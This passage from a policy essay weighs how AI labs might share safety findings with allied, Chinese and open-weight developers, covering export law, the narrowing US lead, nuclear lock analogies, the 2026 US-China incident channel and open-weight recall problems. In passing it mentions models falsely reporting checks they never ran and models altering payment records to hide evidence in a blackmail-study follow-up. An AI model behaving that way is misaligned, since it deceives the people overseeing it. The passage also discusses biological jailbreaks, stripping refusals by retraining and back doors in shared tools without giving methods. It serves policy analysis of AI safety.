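Export law is a more practical obstacle. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with goods or unpublished technical information without a licence. Zhipu AI, which signed the Seoul commitments, has been on the list since January 2025. In 2026 the government also put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, for 18 days. But the rules generally exempt published information, so a lab that can't lawfully email Zhipu about a faulty training reward can usually publish the same facts. China may soon place similar limits on its own labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports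 that two Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to their export-control list, partly out of concern that AI could escape control.

### How much of a lead there is to lose

The last objection is that an American lead makes the world safer. Amodei wrote in his September essay that a Chinese lead would put the United States and everyone else in "grave danger". People who agree see any help to a Chinese lab as a step towards such a lead.

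American models already have only a short lead over foreign ones. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that the lead was once 12–18 months, and that distillation had helped cut it to 4–6 months. The UK AI Security Institute measured the gap between closed and open-weight models in cyber skills, and found that it had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. Meserole was asking for legal help against distillation, which may have influenced his account of the cause, but the British figures also show a narrowing gap.

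Suppose the lead is five months, and a warning saves a Chinese lab two weeks of investigation. If the lab put all that time into catching up, the warning would use up about a tenth of the lead. Handing over a method that took a year to develop could use up much more, at least if the method also made the rival's model more capable. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is only just ahead takes fewer precautions, so there is some basis for objecting that warnings shrink the lead. But the objection holds only if the leader uses its lead to be more cautious. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. A lab that says this has some grounds for the objection, which a lab that releases each model as fast as it can mostly lacks.

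The estimates also suggest that if a lab discovers a dangerous new cyber capability today, an open-weight model may have it in four to seven months, whether or not the lab tells anyone. Staying silent can give defenders that much time, but probably not much more.

### Locks for an enemy's nuclear weapons

Governments have faced a harder version of this problem. In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that killed Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech.

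In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies when states help rivals in this way. He explains the American openness partly by the simplicity of the early locks, because officials could describe the basic design without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. More complex safety technology is harder to share because engineers from both sides have to work together, which requires trust and reveals more sensitive information.

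Opponents of sharing such locks can argue that a government that trusts its safeguards may keep more weapons ready to fire or move them closer to the front. This risk compensation argument was never easy to settle for nuclear weapons either. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had considered giving the locks to Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001 but decided against it, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials also feared that American devices would contain a hidden off switch.

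A Chinese lab would have the same fear about a safety filter written in California. It could more easily trust a warning that came with enough evidence to repeat the test on its own model. The comparison supports sharing the idea before the technology, and publishing it where possible, as McNaughton did. It gives less guidance about who should decide, because the locks belonged to a government that could weigh the military consequences, and a company can't do that well by itself.

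Such cooperation is also fragile. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes how the two countries began working together on nuclear science, power and safety after the political opening of the early 1970s. China had started late and was eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), strategic competition has since derailed the official work, though experts from both sides met at the centre in July 2026.

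### Safety research that rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which parts of AI safety would be least dangerous to work on with a rival state. It considers four dangers: the work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own state, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a back door.

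Bucknall and colleagues judged two areas easier for rivals to cooperate on than the rest. The first is verification, or checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. A rival could hide a back door in a jointly built checking tool and then pretend to comply, so the researchers suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find faults. The second is shared protocols, which mostly record what both sides already know. These could include a common definition of an AI incident and rules about whom to tell.

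Joint testing of models looked harder. Testers use techniques that draw out the most a model can do, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own model. A precise test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress. Shared infrastructure, such as a common computing cluster, could serve almost any purpose, including harmful ones. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against joint testing or shared infrastructure, and note that general testing software carries much less risk.

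That assessment covered joint research, which involves more contact than a one-way warning, but its reasoning still applies. Warning that a common reward teaches models to lie is similar to sharing a protocol, while handing over a set of working biological jailbreaks is closer to the sensitive kind of testing. American and Chinese scientists already cooperate. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common home of American AI safety researchers' foreign co-authors, although most American papers in the field have no foreign authors.

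### Contact between Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China talked about AI more in 2026 than in any earlier year. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials said these talks would give Washington useful insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks left out chip export controls, one of the main disputes between the two countries (Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

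Days later Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the countries expected to compare how they review advanced models before deployment. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That goes beyond the agreement Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

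The alert channel could become the first official route for warnings between the two countries' labs, but as of mid-November it was far from being one. EconoTimes found that public statements didn't specify who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worried that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Contact between the two countries has also failed in a crisis before. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

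Two analysts quoted by Lim and Kok disagree mildly about the channel's value. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks it could work without trust, because both sides need only accept that they have vulnerabilities in common. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, doubts the two sides will use it well and points out that it doesn't include the companies. The companies' exclusion matters most here. The channel is for serious incidents, and most findings worth sharing come before any incident. A lab that wants to tell DeepSeek about a training flaw would have to persuade an American agency to pass on a message that the channel wasn't designed to carry.

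No American lab is publicly known to have privately warned a Chinese lab about a safety problem, or to have received such a warning from one. They learn of each other's findings through publication. In the 2026 follow-up to the blackmail study, for example, Lynch and colleagues reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot models usually altered the records of a suspicious payment when asked to clean up the evidence, and both developers could read the report. Unofficial meetings also help a little. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security, described shared concerns about cyberattacks and biological risks in an interview for Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

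### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can quickly add a filter for every user, block an account or withdraw the model. Once a developer has released a model's weights, other people have copies. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and other developers may already have built products on the faulty one.

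Suppose a flaw would cause 12 expected deaths over a model's first year in use, one each month, and the developer is warned a month after release instead of before it. If the developer hosts the model and repairs it at once, the delay causes one expected death. If it has released the weights and half the users never install the repaired version, the delay causes one expected death in the first month and 5.5 over the rest of the year. This assumes that users would prefer a safer model. Someone who wants help with a weapon will deliberately keep the old copy, and a late warning won't prevent that.

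For some hazards, a warning even the day before release comes too late. Just Security notes that people can cheaply retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The more durable defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model trained on data with hazardous biology filtered out withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining intended to restore that knowledge, though it could still use such information if a user supplied it. A developer can filter the data only before the main training run, months ahead of release. So a lab that learns that models of a certain size become useful for weapons work should tell open-weight developers when it finds out, without waiting to see what they release.

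The case for sharing the details of an attack with open-weight developers is weaker. A biological jailbreak adds little to the danger of an open-weight model, because an attacker can remove the model's refusals in other ways. The developer also can't block the prompts on other people's machines. Sharing the details therefore adds almost no chance of preventing harm (*q* in the earlier formula), while a leak would still threaten every hosted model. An exception is the developer's own hosted service, where a filter would work.

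A lab that finds a flaw can test thoroughly whether a rival's open-weight model shares it, without an account or anyone's permission, and can sometimes repair it. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to stop avoiding subjects the Chinese government censors. A lab could publish a repaired version of a rival's open-weight model in the same way, though users would have to choose to use it.

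### Small developers

The Forum has no startup members, and many open-weight models come from small companies, universities or individuals. A finder can't write to all of these developers, and it shouldn't if the finding is a biological jailbreak. It can reach many of them through the larger developers whose models they adapt, since an adapted model usually inherits the original's flaws. It could also ask Hugging Face, where most of them publish, to notify everyone who has uploaded a version of the affected model. This would work for case A, which contains nothing dangerous.

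Small developers may not believe a warning from a large closed lab. At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister cautioned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology", and Delangue argued that the greater risk was a few companies controlling AI. A message telling open-weight developers to hold back a model will look self-serving unless it includes a test they can run. If the test would be dangerous, a government institute that sells no models is better placed to give the warning.

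### What each group may be told

A lab that belongs to two of these groups should get the more cautious of the two treatments. The exception is that an open-weight developer with a well-secured hosted service can receive the information it needs to protect that service.

| Finding | Allied developers | Adversary-state developers | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: model reports checks it never ran | Warning, evidence and fix, sent directly | The same, by publication | The same, before release if possible |
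| B: biological jailbreak with no fix | Full details, to named people at secure labs | A general notice that safeguards are weaker than they look | Advice to filter training data and test before release, without the prompts |
| C: unexpected dangerous capability | A request to test for it, once governments know | Nothing specific, unless a release is near | A request from a government institute to test before release |

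In case A, the finder need not treat foreign and domestic developers differently, because it can lawfully publish the finding to everyone and a leak does no harm. In case B, it can warn a Chinese lab by publishing the general notice, without deciding whether to trust anyone there. If an American agency objects even to that, the finder should ask why, since the notice helps an attacker very little.

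Case C is hardest when a Chinese lab is about to release the weights of a model that probably has the capability. Telling that lab means, in effect, telling Beijing. But the lab has already trained the model, so Beijing could find the capability without help, and within weeks anyone with enough computing power could download the model. The finder should ask its government to use the incident channel before the release. The warning should name the ability to test for but leave out how the finder's own model does it. Beijing could use the capability itself after learning of it a little early, but if it also persuades the lab to keep the weights private, far fewer people will be able to use it.
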